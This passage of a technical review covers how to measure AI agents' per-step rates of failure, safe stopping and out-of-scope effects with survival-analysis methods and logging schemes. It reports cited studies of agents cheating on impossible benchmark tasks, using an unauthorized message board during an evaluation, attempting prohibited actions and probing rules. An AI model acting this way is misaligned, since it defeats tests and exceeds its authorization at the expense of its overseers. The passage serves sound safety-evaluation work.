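Stopping makes little difference by step 11, when most runs would still be going without it, but much more in long runs. In this example it also loses many completions, because the agent stops as often on tasks it could have finished as on hopeless ones. An agent that stops mainly on hopeless tasks would lose fewer.

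Safe stopping matters most on impossible tasks. With s at zero and the other rates unchanged, the risk with no limit rises from 3.8% to 0.1/0.6, or 17%. If the agent never stops and nothing halts it, it will eventually cause an out-of-scope effect. Bouke finds a large difference of this kind in OpenAI's figures on agents that used an unauthorized message board during an evaluation. No model had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board were among them. A never-solved task was therefore about 47 times as likely to be discussed as one that some model had solved. Runs on impossible tasks probably also last longer, so we can't tell from this ratio how much of the difference comes from a higher rate per step.

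Giving an agent a way to stop can greatly reduce cheating. In ImpossibleBench, a benchmark whose tests contradict the task's instructions, GPT-5 cheated on 54% of tasks in one set, and on 9% when it could flag a task for a person. Bouke reads this as consistent with a higher safe-stop rate, but the benchmark didn't record stops as an outcome, and being able to flag tasks may also have made the agent less inclined to cheat.

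A stop should count only if the run ends there. In HopRefusalBench, where agents answer questions by searching, further searching overturned between 20.4% and 67.3% of initially correct refusals. In one incident Bouke reviews, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to abort its task, failed because of a misconfiguration, and then tried to give up seven more times. Its safe-stop rate was zero, although it clearly would have stopped if the abort had worked. The log therefore needs one field for whether the agent tried to stop and another for whether the harness ended the run.

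### The agent's attempts and what the environment allows

An out-of-scope effect requires the agent to try something and the environment to let it happen. Bouke writes this as

e_t = a_t × b_t

Here a_t is the probability that the agent attempts an out-of-scope action at step t, given that the run is still going, and b_t is the probability that such an attempt takes effect. The environment may block an attempt, and the run then usually continues.

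To estimate a and b, the log must record blocked attempts. Suppose 10,000 steps contain 50 out-of-scope attempts, of which the harness blocked 40. Then a is 0.5%, b is 20% and e is 0.1%, as for the agent above. If the operator moves this agent to a system that blocks nothing, b becomes 100% and e rises to 0.5%. The risk with no step limit rises from 3.8% to 17%, and the largest budget for a 1% risk falls from eleven steps to two. The operator could not have predicted this change from a log that recorded only the ten attempts that took effect.

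Environments differ widely in what they allow. Bouke cites one study in which a model attempted prohibited actions in 82% of runs and carried them out in 41%, and another in which 23 of 25 runs contained an attempt and an attempt took effect in 3. Among runs with an attempt, at least one therefore succeeded in about half of them in the first study and 13% in the second. The success rate per attempt is lower than these per-run rates if agents tried more than once.

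A test that blocks prohibited actions can make an agent look harmless. In a study of 840 runs, agents made no unauthorized tool calls, but the harness blocked the prohibited tools, so by Bouke's reading no violation was possible however often the agents tried. The same agents probed the rules more often at the highest effort setting. Leaving unsafe tools working shows how the agent itself behaves. In another study that did this, restoring the original limits on what the agent was authorized to do cut the rate of out-of-scope effects from 62% to 0%. The environment would still have allowed every attempt, so the entire drop came from a change in what the agent attempted.

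Multiplying a by b is exact, but as Bouke says, it doesn't separate a fixed property of the agent from a fixed property of the environment. According to Anthropic's documentation, when the harness denies a tool call, Claude typically tries a different approach or reports that it couldn't proceed. Tightening the permissions can therefore change a as well as b, so an analyst should measure both again.

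### Runs that use up their budget

A run that reaches its budget before any other end event is censored, and the log should record its eventual outcome as unknown. *Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) treats answers to maths questions this way, with tokens as the unit of exposure and a cap of 4,096. In one example, Qwen3-8B tried the same question three times. It answered correctly after 1,478 tokens, answered wrongly after 3,032, and was still calculating at the cap. Accuracy among finished answers would be 100% with a budget of 2,000 tokens but is 50% with 4,096, because the budget determines which runs finish.

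Counting unfinished runs as failures or as harmless is no better. Suppose an analyst tests 1,000 runs, half with a budget of 20 steps and half with 40. During the first 20 steps, 10 runs have an out-of-scope effect and 590 end in other ways, which leaves 400. Half of those reach their budget at step 20. The other 200 go on, and 4 of them have an out-of-scope effect by step 40. Dividing all 14 effects by 1,000 runs gives 1.4%, which assumes that the 200 censored runs would have done no harm in another 20 steps. The correct estimate of the risk by step 40 adds the two stages:

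10/1,000 + (400/1,000) × (4/200) = 1.0% + 0.8% = 1.8%

This is the Aalen–Johansen estimator, applied to two blocks of steps instead of to each step. It keeps each censored run in the denominator until the run is cut off. If every run has the same budget, it reduces to the number of effects divided by the number of runs, which is valid only up to that budget. Estimating the risk for longer runs would still require other data or assumptions.

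This only works if censoring is administrative, meaning that the test's design sets the limit in advance, regardless of how the run is going. A rule that halts runs when they seem stuck doesn't meet this condition, because the agent may be most likely to try something drastic when it is stuck. These halts should be logged as competing events, under the code for a monitor.

A content filter reacts to what a run contains, so an analyst shouldn't treat the crashes it causes as censoring unless there is evidence that they are unrelated to the risk. In 26 of 58 runs of one multi-agent system that Wang and colleagues examined, the model provider's content filter ended the loop. In 25 of them, the harness then printed a final answer that no agent had produced, and the dataset's labels attributed 21 of those failures to an agent other than the one whose call had crashed.

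Common tools record enough to make these distinctions, but their headline results don't always show them. In Inspect, runs that hit a limit still receive a score, "nearly always as 'incorrect'", according to UK AISI. UK AISI's *inspect_ai.log* shows that the log has separate fields for the limit that halted the run and for any error. Anthropic's Agent SDK has separate codes for success, the turn limit, the spending limit and a crash. However, its loop ends normally whenever the model responds without a tool call, so a run that ends with an explanation of why the agent couldn't proceed would presumably carry the same "success" code as a completed task.

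### What published evaluations record

Bouke checked how much of this information is publicly available by auditing 22 incident reports and 102 multi-step agent evaluations, all from January 2025 to September 2026.

| What the evaluation records | Evaluations out of 102 |
|---|---|
| An out-of-scope effect or a breach of the task's specification | 87 |
| Safe stopping as an outcome of its own | 26 |
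| Both of these as outcomes of their own | 20 |
| Blocked attempts, at least partly distinguished from effects | 23 |
| Trajectories step by step, in full or in part | 26 |
| Budget exhaustion merged with failure | 79 |
| No statement of whether the agent knew its budget | 90 |

The evaluations used 17 different units for an attempt, from a tool call to a minute of clock time, and 53 of them had no budget that could serve as a measure of exposure. None recorded all the data needed for the model. The study of 840 runs came closest. It had fixed budgets of 20 and 32 turns and logged both blocked and effective calls, but it didn't code safe stops.

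The incident reports have different gaps. In 20 of the 22 incidents, the agent had an effect outside its approved scope. In six, the agent couldn't complete its task within that scope, and nine reports don't make clear whether it could. In 13 incidents the agent continued instead of stopping, and five reports don't mention stopping. Incident reports can't supply a or b, because each report starts from an attempt that succeeded and rarely includes a count of those that failed.

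These counts come from a preprint with one main extractor. A second extractor, who hadn't seen the first answers, agreed on whether the agent stopped safely in 77% of incidents and on whether the task was feasible in 55%. For a sample of 30 evaluations, agreement on whether exhaustion, blocked attempts and trajectories were recorded separately was 73% to 77%. A third pass settled the answers for 50 evaluations, and the other 52 rest on a single reading. Bouke also counted an evaluation as merging exhaustion with failure if its authors didn't mention the difference, so some of the 79 may have kept the two apart in unpublished logs. Counting every unclear case as merged would raise the number to 90. The exact figures are uncertain, but only much larger errors would overturn the conclusion that rates per step can't be calculated from most published results.

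### A minimal log

The table adapts Bouke's proposed record to the terms used here and adds the other units of exposure and the external changes.

| Field | What to record |
|---|---|
| Run | Identifiers for the run, task, model and harness version, and for any group of runs that share a task or environment |
| Feasibility | Whether the agent can complete the task with the actions it is allowed to take |
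| Budget | The limit, its unit, and whether the agent knows it |
| Step | The step number in a unit fixed in advance, with the turn, tokens and time alongside |
| External change | Whether the step changed anything outside the agent |
| Event | Continuation, blocked attempt, completion, safe stop, out-of-scope effect, halt by a monitor, or other |
| Stop attempt | Whether the agent tried to stop, and whether the harness obeyed |
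| End of the run | The agent, the budget, a monitor or a crash |
| Aftermath | Whether anyone detected or reversed an out-of-scope effect, and what the agent did next |
| Source | A pointer to the full trajectory, so that someone else can check the codes |

The log should record completion and harm separately. In *AgentS4D* (2026), a benchmark of risks in agents that work with a user's files and tools, 4,344 of 4,461 unsafe runs (97%) still passed the test for completing the task. A log with a single outcome field would have recorded nearly all of them as successes. The benchmark is designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, so the number of unsafe runs does not indicate how common they are in ordinary use. Where possible, the analyst should also check effects in the environment, for example by counting the payments the seller received, rather than rely on the agent's own account.

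Suppose the traveller authorizes one payment per booking, and the agent has a budget of 20 steps. The log might look like this:

| Step | Action | External change | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Searches the timetable | No | Continuation |
| 2 | Tries to open the traveller's email | No | Blocked attempt |
| 3 | Pays, and the page times out | Yes | Continuation |
| 4 | Pays again | Yes | Out-of-scope effect |
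| 5 | Enters the dates in the calendar | Yes | Aftermath |
| 6 | Reports that the booking is complete | No | Aftermath |

The run contributes four steps of exposure, two out-of-scope attempts and one effect.

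## Measuring the failure rate step by step

With logs like this from many runs, an analyst can estimate the hazard at any step by dividing the number of runs in which the event first happens at that step by the number that reach the step without it. The cleanest data come from an experiment that keeps the type of task fixed and changes only its length.

### A controlled-length experiment

Suppose an agent has to copy appointments from a list into a calendar, with one tool call per appointment. The analyst prepares lists of 10, 20 and 40 appointments, runs the agent 100 times at each length, and has a program compare every entry with the list. The event recorded for each run is the first wrong entry.

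| Steps | Runs without an error at the start | Runs with a first error here | Share | Hazard per step | Chance of no error so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–10 | 300 | 30 | 10% | 1.0% | 90% |
| 11–20 | 180 | 18 | 10% | 1.0% | 81% |
| 21–40 | 81 | 27 | 33% | 2.0% | 54% |

Of the 270 runs that get through ten steps without an error, 90 finish there because their list is short, and 180 go on. The last column is a Kaplan–Meier curve, a standard method in medical statistics. It multiplies the shares of runs that get through each block without an error, which gives 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.67 = 0.54. The full method does this at every step, but blocks give the same answer here because runs finish only at the end of a block.

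In this example the hazard doubles after step 20, but the evidence for this is weak. It comes from 81 runs, and the 95% interval for the hazard in that block is about 1.4% to 2.9% per step.

The table also assumes that the first ten steps of a long task are as risky as a ten-step task. The analyst can check this by comparing failure rates over the same steps in runs of all three lengths. If runs with 40 appointments go wrong more often in their first ten entries than shorter runs do, perhaps because the longer list distracts the model, the hazard depends on the length of the task as well as the step's position in the run.

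Repeated runs of one task share that task's difficulties, so 100 runs on a single list give less information about lists in general than one run on each of 100 lists. When tasks repeat, the analyst should compute confidence intervals by resampling whole tasks, not single runs. Testing order can also bias the results. In a pilot for *Beyond pass@1*, three models on free accounts used up their daily quotas after the short tasks and before the long ones, which inflated their apparent success rates by up to 15%. Running the task lengths in random order avoids that bias.

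A regression can handle several conditions at once. Each run contributes one row for each step up to its first error or its end, and the row holds a 1 if the error happens there and a 0 otherwise. A logistic regression on these rows estimates

ln(h / (1 − h)) = α_t + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Here h is the hazard, α_t is the baseline for step t, and the x's describe conditions such as which model is running. Exponentiating each β gives an odds ratio. An odds ratio of 2 means that the condition doubles the odds of the event at every step.

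### Three shapes of hazard

*Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) uses both methods in an adaptation of the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait and get two. At each of 20 steps, an agent chooses to wait or eat. Eating ends the run, and runs in which the agent waits to the end are censored at step 20. The researchers varied the age and appetite of the character the agent played, whether it could see what others did, and whether it had to question itself before deciding. They collected 84,540 runs across eight models and 64 combinations of conditions.

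About 6.2% of the agents ate at the first opportunity, and 17.6% had eaten by the end. Over the other 19 steps, agents that had not yet eaten had an average chance of about 0.7% of eating at each step, a ninth of the chance at the first step. Applying the first step's rate to all 20 steps would give a forecast that 28% of agents wait to the end, but 82% did.

The pooled curve also hides differences between models. GPT-4o-mini had a low hazard at nearly every step, and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite's was concentrated in the first two or three steps. Llama-3.1-8B and Devstral-Small had an early peak and a second rise from step 14 on, which a thirteen-step test would have missed. Judging these shapes by eye is not very reliable. The paper puts Qwen3-235B in the flat group in one place and the early-peak group in another.

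Playing a child instead of an adult multiplied the odds of eating at a given step by 8.65, which would raise a hazard of 0.5% to about 4.2%. Seeing other agents' choices made no measurable difference. However, this regression gives all eight models the same baseline shape, shifted up or down, and the curves don't fit that pattern. Fitting each model separately would solve this problem but leave fewer runs for each estimate.

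These numbers are a poor measure of error rates, because eating the marshmallow is a choice, and an agent told to play a child with a craving is arguably following its instructions when it eats. When the researchers removed the characters, almost every agent waited.

### Scoring every step

A program can score each step if the task has one right answer. Open-ended tasks need people or an LLM to judge, and the judge's mistakes can outnumber the agent's. Suppose an agent goes wrong at 0.5% of its steps, and a judge wrongly flags 2% of the good steps and misses 30% of the bad ones. The measured rate is then 0.995 × 2% + 0.005 × 70%, or 2.34%, nearly five times the true rate. An analyst who knows the judge's error rates can correct for them, but the same measured rate gives a corrected figure of 0.2% instead of 0.5% if the judge flags 2.2% of good steps rather than 2%.

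Judges are not yet nearly that accurate on agent runs. In *AgentProcessBench* (Fan, Ye et al., 2026), experts labelled 8,509 steps in 1,000 runs as correct, neutral or wrong, with neutral covering reasonable exploration that leads nowhere. Two experts labelling the same step agreed 89.1% of the time. Of the 20 LLMs given the same task, the best, Gemini-3-Flash-Preview in its thinking mode, matched the final human label on 81.6% of steps. It located the first error correctly in only 65.8% of runs, and a hazard estimate depends on finding that error. The strongest open and closed models also labelled too many steps correct, which would make the estimated hazard too low or place the first error too late.

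The share of wrong steps also depends on the labelling rule. Fan and colleagues label every step that depends on an earlier mistake as wrong, until the agent corrects the mistake or moves on to something unrelated. If an agent misreads a page at step 3 of 10 and never notices, eight of its ten steps count as wrong although it made one mistake. The rule makes labels more consistent, but the share of wrong steps then measures how long mistakes last as well as how often they happen. Under this rule, an agent can also get a higher share of correct steps by giving up early. Qwen3-4B had the lowest success rate of the five agents in the benchmark but a relatively high share of correct steps, because it tended to stop early on hard tasks.

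### Does the rate rise within a run?

*How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (Mittal, 2026) is the most direct test of how length affects agents, with 10,664 runs of nine models on four artificial tasks. In three of them, the agent keeps account balances, tracks a variable among distractions, or applies a series of edits to a short text. In the fourth, it calls a tool to follow a chain of links, each visible only after the one before. The tasks range from 2 to 32 steps, and a simulator checks the results against the correct answer.

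For each of the 36 pairs of model and task, Mittal compared three curves: a constant rate per step, a straight decline, and a sudden cliff. The constant rate fitted best in 28 pairs and the cliff in the other 8. This doesn't establish that the rate is constant in those 28, because the best of three curves can still fit poorly, and the curves are hard to tell apart with only a handful of lengths.

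The chain-following task shows the difficulty. The table gives the success rates of five of the nine models.

| Model | 2 links | 4 links | 8 links | 16 links |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 100% | 100% | 87% | 13% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 100% | 67% | 27% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 100% | 20% | 7% |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite | 20% | 53% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 7% | 13% | 33% |

Qwen2.5-72B scored 87% on chains of eight links. A constant failure rate per link would predict 75% at sixteen links, but the model scored 13%. If the first eight links of a sixteen-link chain are as hard as an eight-link chain, the failure rate rose from about 1.8% per link in the first half to about 21% in the second. The model's perfect scores at two and four links did not predict this increase.

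All the success rates in this task are multiples of one fifteenth, so each probably comes from fifteen runs. Fifteen successes out of fifteen are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 18%, at 95% confidence. Qwen2.5-7B's apparent improvement, from one success in fifteen at four links to five in fifteen at sixteen, is probably due to chance because the samples are so small. Mittal's summary that every model falls from near-perfect success to near zero overstates these results. Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite was never near perfect, and Qwen2.5-7B and DeepSeek-V3 still succeeded in about a third and a quarter of the longest runs, respectively.

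Mittal also reports that step accuracy in long runs falls from 0.58 in the first third to 0.44 in the last, and interprets this as a rising hazard. But that accuracy appears to include the steps after a first error, and Mittal finds that agents rarely recover from one, so accuracy would fall even if the hazard were constant. With a constant 2% hazard and no recovery, accuracy in a thirty-step run would average 90% over the first ten steps and 60% over the last ten. To find out whether the hazard rises, the analyst has to divide the number of first errors at each step by the number of runs that had no earlier error.

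### Step count or context length

Longer runs could fail more often because every step is another chance to go wrong, or because each step gets harder as the context fills up. Chen and colleagues point out that a long task doesn't need a long context, because a harness can summarize as it goes. Mittal gave agents the same operations in three ways: one per turn with the full history, one per turn with a shortened history and a carried-over state, and all in one message. Each doubling of task length multiplied the odds of success by about 0.64 with the full history, 0.50 with the shortened history and 0.67 in one message.

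Mittal concludes that the number of steps drives the decline and context length does not, but the result supports only the narrower claim that cutting the history made things worse. The cut shortened the context, but it also removed intermediate results that the agent could have used. And 32 short operations probably fill only a small part of a context window, so the experiment provides little evidence about runs long enough to fill one. Wang and colleagues cite some evidence on such runs from Vending-Bench, a simulated vending business in which runs can exceed 20 million tokens. Every model had runs that broke down, and the breakdowns did not coincide with the context window filling up.

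None of this work shows how the failure rate changes in current models. The commercial systems Mittal tested were GPT-4o-mini, Claude-3-Haiku and Gemini-2.5-Flash-Lite, and Bogdanov and colleagues used the same three.

### Averaging over unlike tasks

Mittal puts the mean reliability per step at 0.61 and projects a 42% success rate for an eight-step task. But 0.61⁸ is about 2%. Mittal doesn't explain the calculation. The most likely explanation is that the projection raises each pair's reliability to the eighth power and then averages the results.

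Suppose 24% of model-task pairs never make an error, 27% get each step right with probability 0.95, and 49% with probability 0.23. The mean per-step reliability is 0.61. The chance of getting all eight steps of an eight-step task right is 100% in the first group, 66% in the second and practically zero in the third, for an average of 42% across all pairs.

| Steps | Mittal's projection | 0.61 raised to the number of steps | Average over the three groups |
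|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 42% | 2% | 42% |
| 15 | 36% | 0.06% | 37% |
| 20 | 33% | 0.005% | 34% |
| 30 | 30% | Less than 0.0001% | 30% |
| 100 | 24% | Practically 0 | 24% |

The three groups are invented, but they reproduce all five projections to within a percentage point, which no single reliability can do.

If the reliability per step, p, differs between tasks, the average of p^T is at least as large as the average p raised to the power T. The average of p^T gives the share of tasks that end without an error, provided that future tasks come in the same mix, but it isn't the chance of success on any particular task. In the example, the 24% at a hundred steps comes almost entirely from pairs with no errors, and small tests give the least information about those pairs. A pair that made no error in fifteen runs of 32 steps could still, at 95% confidence, have an error rate of 0.6% per step,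 which would give it only a 54% chance of getting through a hundred steps.

The same effect appears in *Beyond pass@1*, which gave 396 tasks to ten open-weight models. The models averaged 50.5% on the long tasks, against the 34% predicted from their average on short tasks. Taking the fourth power of each model's own short-task rate before averaging raises the prediction to 46%, so most of the apparent advantage came from averaging too early. Only Qwen3 30B, as described earlier, and GLM-4.5 Air (78.8% against a predicted 81.1%) did worse than their individual predictions. This is weak support for the paper's claim that reliability generally decays faster than a constant rate implies.

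That benchmark sorts tasks by how long a person would need, but its short and long tasks differ in more than length. Document tasks that take a person 45 to 60 minutes needed only 4 to 8 tool calls from an agent, while software tasks of the same human length needed 15 to 25. Between the shortest and longest tasks, the average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 to 0.44 in software and only from 0.74 to 0.71 in document work. Llama 3.3 70B passed 37.4% of tasks of half an hour to two hours and 54.5% of longer tasks, a difference that more steps of the same kind cannot explain. The longer tasks may also be harder from the start. GLM-4.5 Air ended 1% of short runs and 25% of the longest ones before completing the first part of the task. The paper takes this as a sign that errors persist, but a harder first part would have the same effect.

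Averaging over tasks can also make the hazard seem to fall when it is constant for each task. Suppose half the tasks have a hazard of 5% per step and half 0.5%. The average hazard at the first step is 2.75%. By step 51, most runs on the risky tasks have failed, so the average over the remaining runs is 0.9%.

An analyst who divides all errors by all steps gets a similarly low figure. If every run in this example continues until its first error, the risky runs last 20 steps on average and the safe ones 200, so the pooled rate is 2 errors in 220 steps, or 0.9%. That rate implies an 8.7% risk of an error within ten steps, but the true average is 22.5%. Averaging the two hazards task by task gives 24.3%. This method never underestimates the risk when each task's own rate is constant and its steps are independent, but it can overestimate it by too much to be useful. For Mittal's mix at eight steps,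 it gives a risk of 98%, compared with a projected 58%.

### Errors that lead to more errors

In the software-engineering runs described earlier, a step was far more likely to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one. This may mean that mistakes mislead the agent, but the same gap can arise when no step affects any other. For example, suppose half the tasks are hard and half are easy, and each step has a 30% chance of error in a hard task and a 1% chance in an easy one, regardless of earlier steps. Across all steps, the error rate is then 29% after an error and 13% after a correct step, because a step that follows an error is more likely to be in a hard task.

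Pooled data have misled researchers in this way. Wang and colleagues cite a 2026 study of methods for predicting, partway through a run, whether it will fail. Nearly all the comparisons used to calculate the methods' reported accuracy were between runs of different tasks. Early in a run, the methods could hardly tell a failing run from a successful run of the same task.

Comparing repeated runs of the same task removes the effect of task difficulty. Another 2026 study that Wang and colleagues cite did this with the agent benchmark Toolathlon. After a tool call that departed from the usual path, the next call was 22.7 percentage points more likely to depart too. Introducing errors on purpose is a stronger test. In an experiment that Wang and colleagues also describe, Sinha and colleagues gave models the knowledge and the plan they needed, then inserted wrong outputs into the history. Later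 accuracy fell, and since the researchers chose where to put the errors, task difficulty can't explain the drop. An analyst can do the same with any agent by saving a run, changing one result in a copy, and continuing both versions many times.

### Early faults and late symptoms

A mistake can go unnoticed for a long time during a run. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs and could locate the fault precisely in 88 of them, because those runs came from a dataset with numbered steps. The fault that caused the failure entered at a median of 18% of the way through the run, and the symptom became visible a median of 67% of the run later. In a fifty-step run that matched both medians, the agent would go wrong at about step 9 and the symptom would appear at about step 42.

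If the log records the step where the symptom appears instead of the step where the fault occurred, the estimated hazard is too low at early steps and too high at late ones. The bias is worst in short tests; for example, a test that stopped this run at step 20 would record it as free of errors.

Locating the fault is uncertain. People had already marked the decisive step in these runs, and Wang and colleagues' LLM annotator picked the same step in 40 of the 88, an earlier one in 37 and a later one in 11. Where it picked an earlier step, a wrong assumption had usually entered the plan before the agent acted on it. The annotator's task was to find the earliest fault that led to the failure, which pulls the median toward the start, whereas people had marked the step whose correction would have avoided the failure.

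The 18% is a fraction of the whole run's length, and a run that has gone wrong often continues for many more actions, so the figure doesn't mean that the hazard is highest at the start. The agent that renamed itself, for example, made its mistakes within about the first 17 of its 98 actions. If the harness had stopped it after 34 actions, the same mistakes would have come halfway through the run.

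The kind of fault affects whether a step-by-step check can catch it. Wang and colleagues classed 42% of the faults as wrong decisions despite adequate information, 26% as invented facts or results, and 11% as misread or ignored observations. A check that only looks for error messages from tool calls would miss most of these. In some runs the agent passed a placeholder to a tool, such as a made-up file path, and the tool reported success.

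### Recovery

To measure recovery, the analyst must keep scoring after the first error and record when the agent has corrected the mistake, not just when it retries. In 34 of the 95 failed runs, the agent responded after going wrong, usually by retrying or making a new plan. Four of these responses removed part of the error, and none removed all of it. Typically the new plan changed the next action but kept the false belief, and the agent fell back into the same loop in a different form.

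Unlike this sample of failures, Fan and colleagues' benchmark also includes successful runs. Its successful customer-service runs from τ²-bench averaged 12.6 steps, and experts labelled 8% of those steps as wrong, or about one per run. In its successful multi-step question-answering runs from HotpotQA, 14% of steps were wrong. Because agents can recover from errors, the hazard of a first error overstates the risk that the task fails. The analyst also needs a recovery rate, which a Markov model can include.

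That rate may depend on the kind of mistake. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent to its state just before the fault would have been enough in 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in the plan, the instructions or the rule for stopping, and the restored agent would probably have repeated it. Counting only the first fault also misses the second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 runs.

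### How far direct measurement reaches

The precision of a measured rate depends mainly on how many errors the analyst has seen. With 10 errors, the 95% interval extends about a factor of two in either direction. With 100, it extends about 20%. At one error per thousand steps, seeing 100 errors takes about 100,000 steps. To check with the same precision whether the rate changes over a run, the analyst needs that many steps from each stretch of the run.

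Measuring the failure rate at late steps takes especially many runs, because few get that far without an error. With a 1% chance of error at each step, only about one run in 23,000 gets through 1,000 steps. Starting new runs from saved copies of error-free ones gets more runs to the late steps, but the new runs all inherit the histories of those that happened to survive. Bogdanov and colleagues stopped at 20 steps, Mittal at 32, and *Beyond pass@1* at no more than 70. For runs of a thousand steps, analysts have mostly had to infer the rate from how much less often agents succeed at tasks that take people longer.

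## Estimating a failure rate from task length

Agents succeed less often at tasks that take people longer, so an analyst can try to estimate a failure rate from that decline. Most such estimates use METR's data. The newer of its two task suites has 228 tasks, which take a skilled person from a second to more than 20 hours. A model usually attempts each task about eight times, and every run either passes or fails.

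In a March note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives the curve that it fits to each model's results:

S(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a human, S(t) is the chance that the model completes a task of that length, and h is the 50% time horizon. S(t) follows a log-logistic curve with slope β, so each doubling of task length divides the odds of success by 2^β. With a horizon of two hours and a slope of 1, a model completes 67% of one-hour tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 33% of four-hour tasks.

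### The half-life hypothesis

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed a simpler curve, with one parameter instead of two:

S(t) = 0.5^(t/h)

This is the baseline formula with human minutes in place of steps, so the agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that a person would need for the task. Its success rate halves each time the task gets longer by h, the agent's half-life. A half-life of two hours means a hazard of ln 2/120, or 0.58%, per human-minute. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success, so an agent that completes 80% of half-hour tasks completes 64% of one-hour tasks.

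Ord reasons that a long task is a chain of subtasks that must all succeed. If the chance of failure depends only on the total human time, an hour-long task is as hard as six ten-minute tasks in a row. The fit would also suggest that agents are bad at recovering from earlier mistakes.

An analyst who knows how many steps the agent takes can convert the half-life into a failure rate per step. If a two-hour task takes about 60 steps, a 50% success rate corresponds to a hazard of 1 − 0.5^(1/60), or about 1.1% per step. This rate counts only errors that make the run fail, so it can be far below the share of steps a judge would label as wrong.

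If the hazard rate is constant, the 80% horizon should be about a third of the 50% horizon, because 0.8 is 0.5^0.322. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, METR estimated 59 minutes at 50% and 15 minutes at 80%, a ratio of 0.25, which Ord considered within the margin of error. The mismatch is larger for Claude Opus 4.6. METR estimated its 50% horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes and its 80% horizon at about 1 hour 10 minutes, a ratio of 0.1, whereas a constant hazard rate would put the 80% horizon at about 3 hours 50 minutes.

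Neither the 50% nor the 80% horizon is precise. In January, METR (2026) estimated Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The two horizons also aren't independent measurements, because METR reads both off the same two-parameter curve. In one test, METR changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes. This removed a few failures that had flattened the curve, so the 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours, but the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9.

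### Hazards that seem to decline

Hamilton (2026) tried the Weibull curve, a standard tool of survival analysis that allows the hazard to change:

S(t) = 0.5^((t/h)^κ)

If the shape, κ, is 1, the hazard is constant and this is Ord's curve. The hazard falls as t grows if κ is below 1 and rises if κ is above 1. With a two-hour horizon and a κ of 0.6, the curve implies a 3.8% chance of failure in the first human-minute and a 0.46% chance in the 61st. With a constant hazard, the chance would be 0.58% in every minute.

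Every model Hamilton tested had a shape parameter below 1, and the best models were mostly between 0.6 and 0.9. The human curve had a shape of about 0.37. Hamilton interpreted the shapes below 1 as a sign that runs become less likely to fail once they survive the early stages, and the lower human shape as a sign that people correct their errors better than models do. Larger models had lower hazards overall, but their shapes were no closer to the human shape.

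In February 2026, Ord withdrew the half-life hypothesis in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* because the Weibull shape parameter was significantly below 1 for every model. A better fit alone would not have been enough evidence, since a Weibull curve includes a constant hazard as a special case and so always fits at least as well.

Hamilton found that the Weibull curve fitted better for seven models and METR's log-logistic curve fitted better for another seven. The two curves are almost identical between 20% and 80% success, where most of the information lies, but diverge for very short and very long tasks.

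### Different tasks can produce the same curve

Each point on the curve comes from a different set of tasks, and METR never observes one task at two lengths. *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, November 2026) showed that the curve therefore can't establish that hazards decline within a task, although Hamilton and Ord both read it as a record of what happens during a task.

Suppose every task has a constant hazard, λ per human-minute, but λ differs between tasks. Most tasks have a low rate and a few have a very high one, following an exponential distribution with mean 1/h. An agent completes a task of length t with probability e^(−λt). Averaging over the tasks gives

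∫₀^∞ h e^(−hλ) × e^(−λt) dλ = h/(h + t) = 1/(1 + t/h)

This is METR's curve with a slope of 1. If h is two hours, the implied hazard falls from 0.83% per minute at the start to 0.42% after two hours, although no task in the mixture has a falling hazard. The fall comes from the averaging effect in the previous section, with a continuous range of rates instead of two. A slope of 1 makes the 80% horizon exactly a quarter of the 50% horizon, almost the same as the ratio for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

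Zhao generalizes this result by letting the hazard within each task follow a Weibull form with shape w, and letting task difficulty vary in any way that doesn't depend on length. A log-logistic curve with slope β can then come from any w ≥ β, and a Weibull curve with shape κ from any w ≥ κ. A fitted shape of 0.6 is therefore compatible with hazards that fall within each task (w = 0.8), stay constant (w = 1) or rise (w = 2), depending on how much the tasks differ. In one of Zhao's simulations, tasks with constant hazards and widely varying difficulty produced a fitted shape of 0.53.

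A log-logistic curve with a slope above 1 can't come from a mixture of constant hazards, because the hazard of such a mixture never rises. An analyst can check the slope from the published horizons, since it is above 1 only if the 80% horizon is more than a quarter of the 50% horizon.

Ord had raised the possibility of a mixture in a footnote to the 2025 paper, and noted that the human curve pools people of different ability. People succeeded at about half the tasks that took 1.5 hours. With a constant hazard, they would have succeeded at 6% of 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded at more than 20%. This may mean that people recover from errors, as Hamilton suggests, or only that some of them were much better than others.

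Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR estimates that 80% of individual timings fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert guesses within a factor of four. The guesses matter most for the longest tasks, because METR timed people on only 5 of its 31 tasks of eight hours or more. A rough correction for this noise lowered Opus 4.6's 50% horizon by 36%, to 7 hours 38 minutes, and raised its 80% horizon by 9%. METR stresses that the size of the correction is very uncertain.

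### Running the same task more than once

Repeated runs show how much success rates vary among tasks of the same length, which the curve does not. The usual measure is pass^k, the probability that k runs of the same task all succeed. Two agents can have the same single-run success rate of 50% but different values of pass^2. It is 25% for an agent that solves every task half the time, and 50% for one that always solves half of the tasks and never solves the others.

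An analyst can estimate pass^2 by counting pairs of runs. If a task has eight runs and six succeed, 6 × 5 = 30 of the 8 × 7 = 56 ordered pairs contain two successes, so the estimate for that task is 54%. Squaring the observed success rate of 75% would give 56%, but this method slightly overestimates pass^2 on average.

In Zhao's model, the chance of completing a task with difficulty Z and human time t is

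p = e^(−Z × (t/s)^w)

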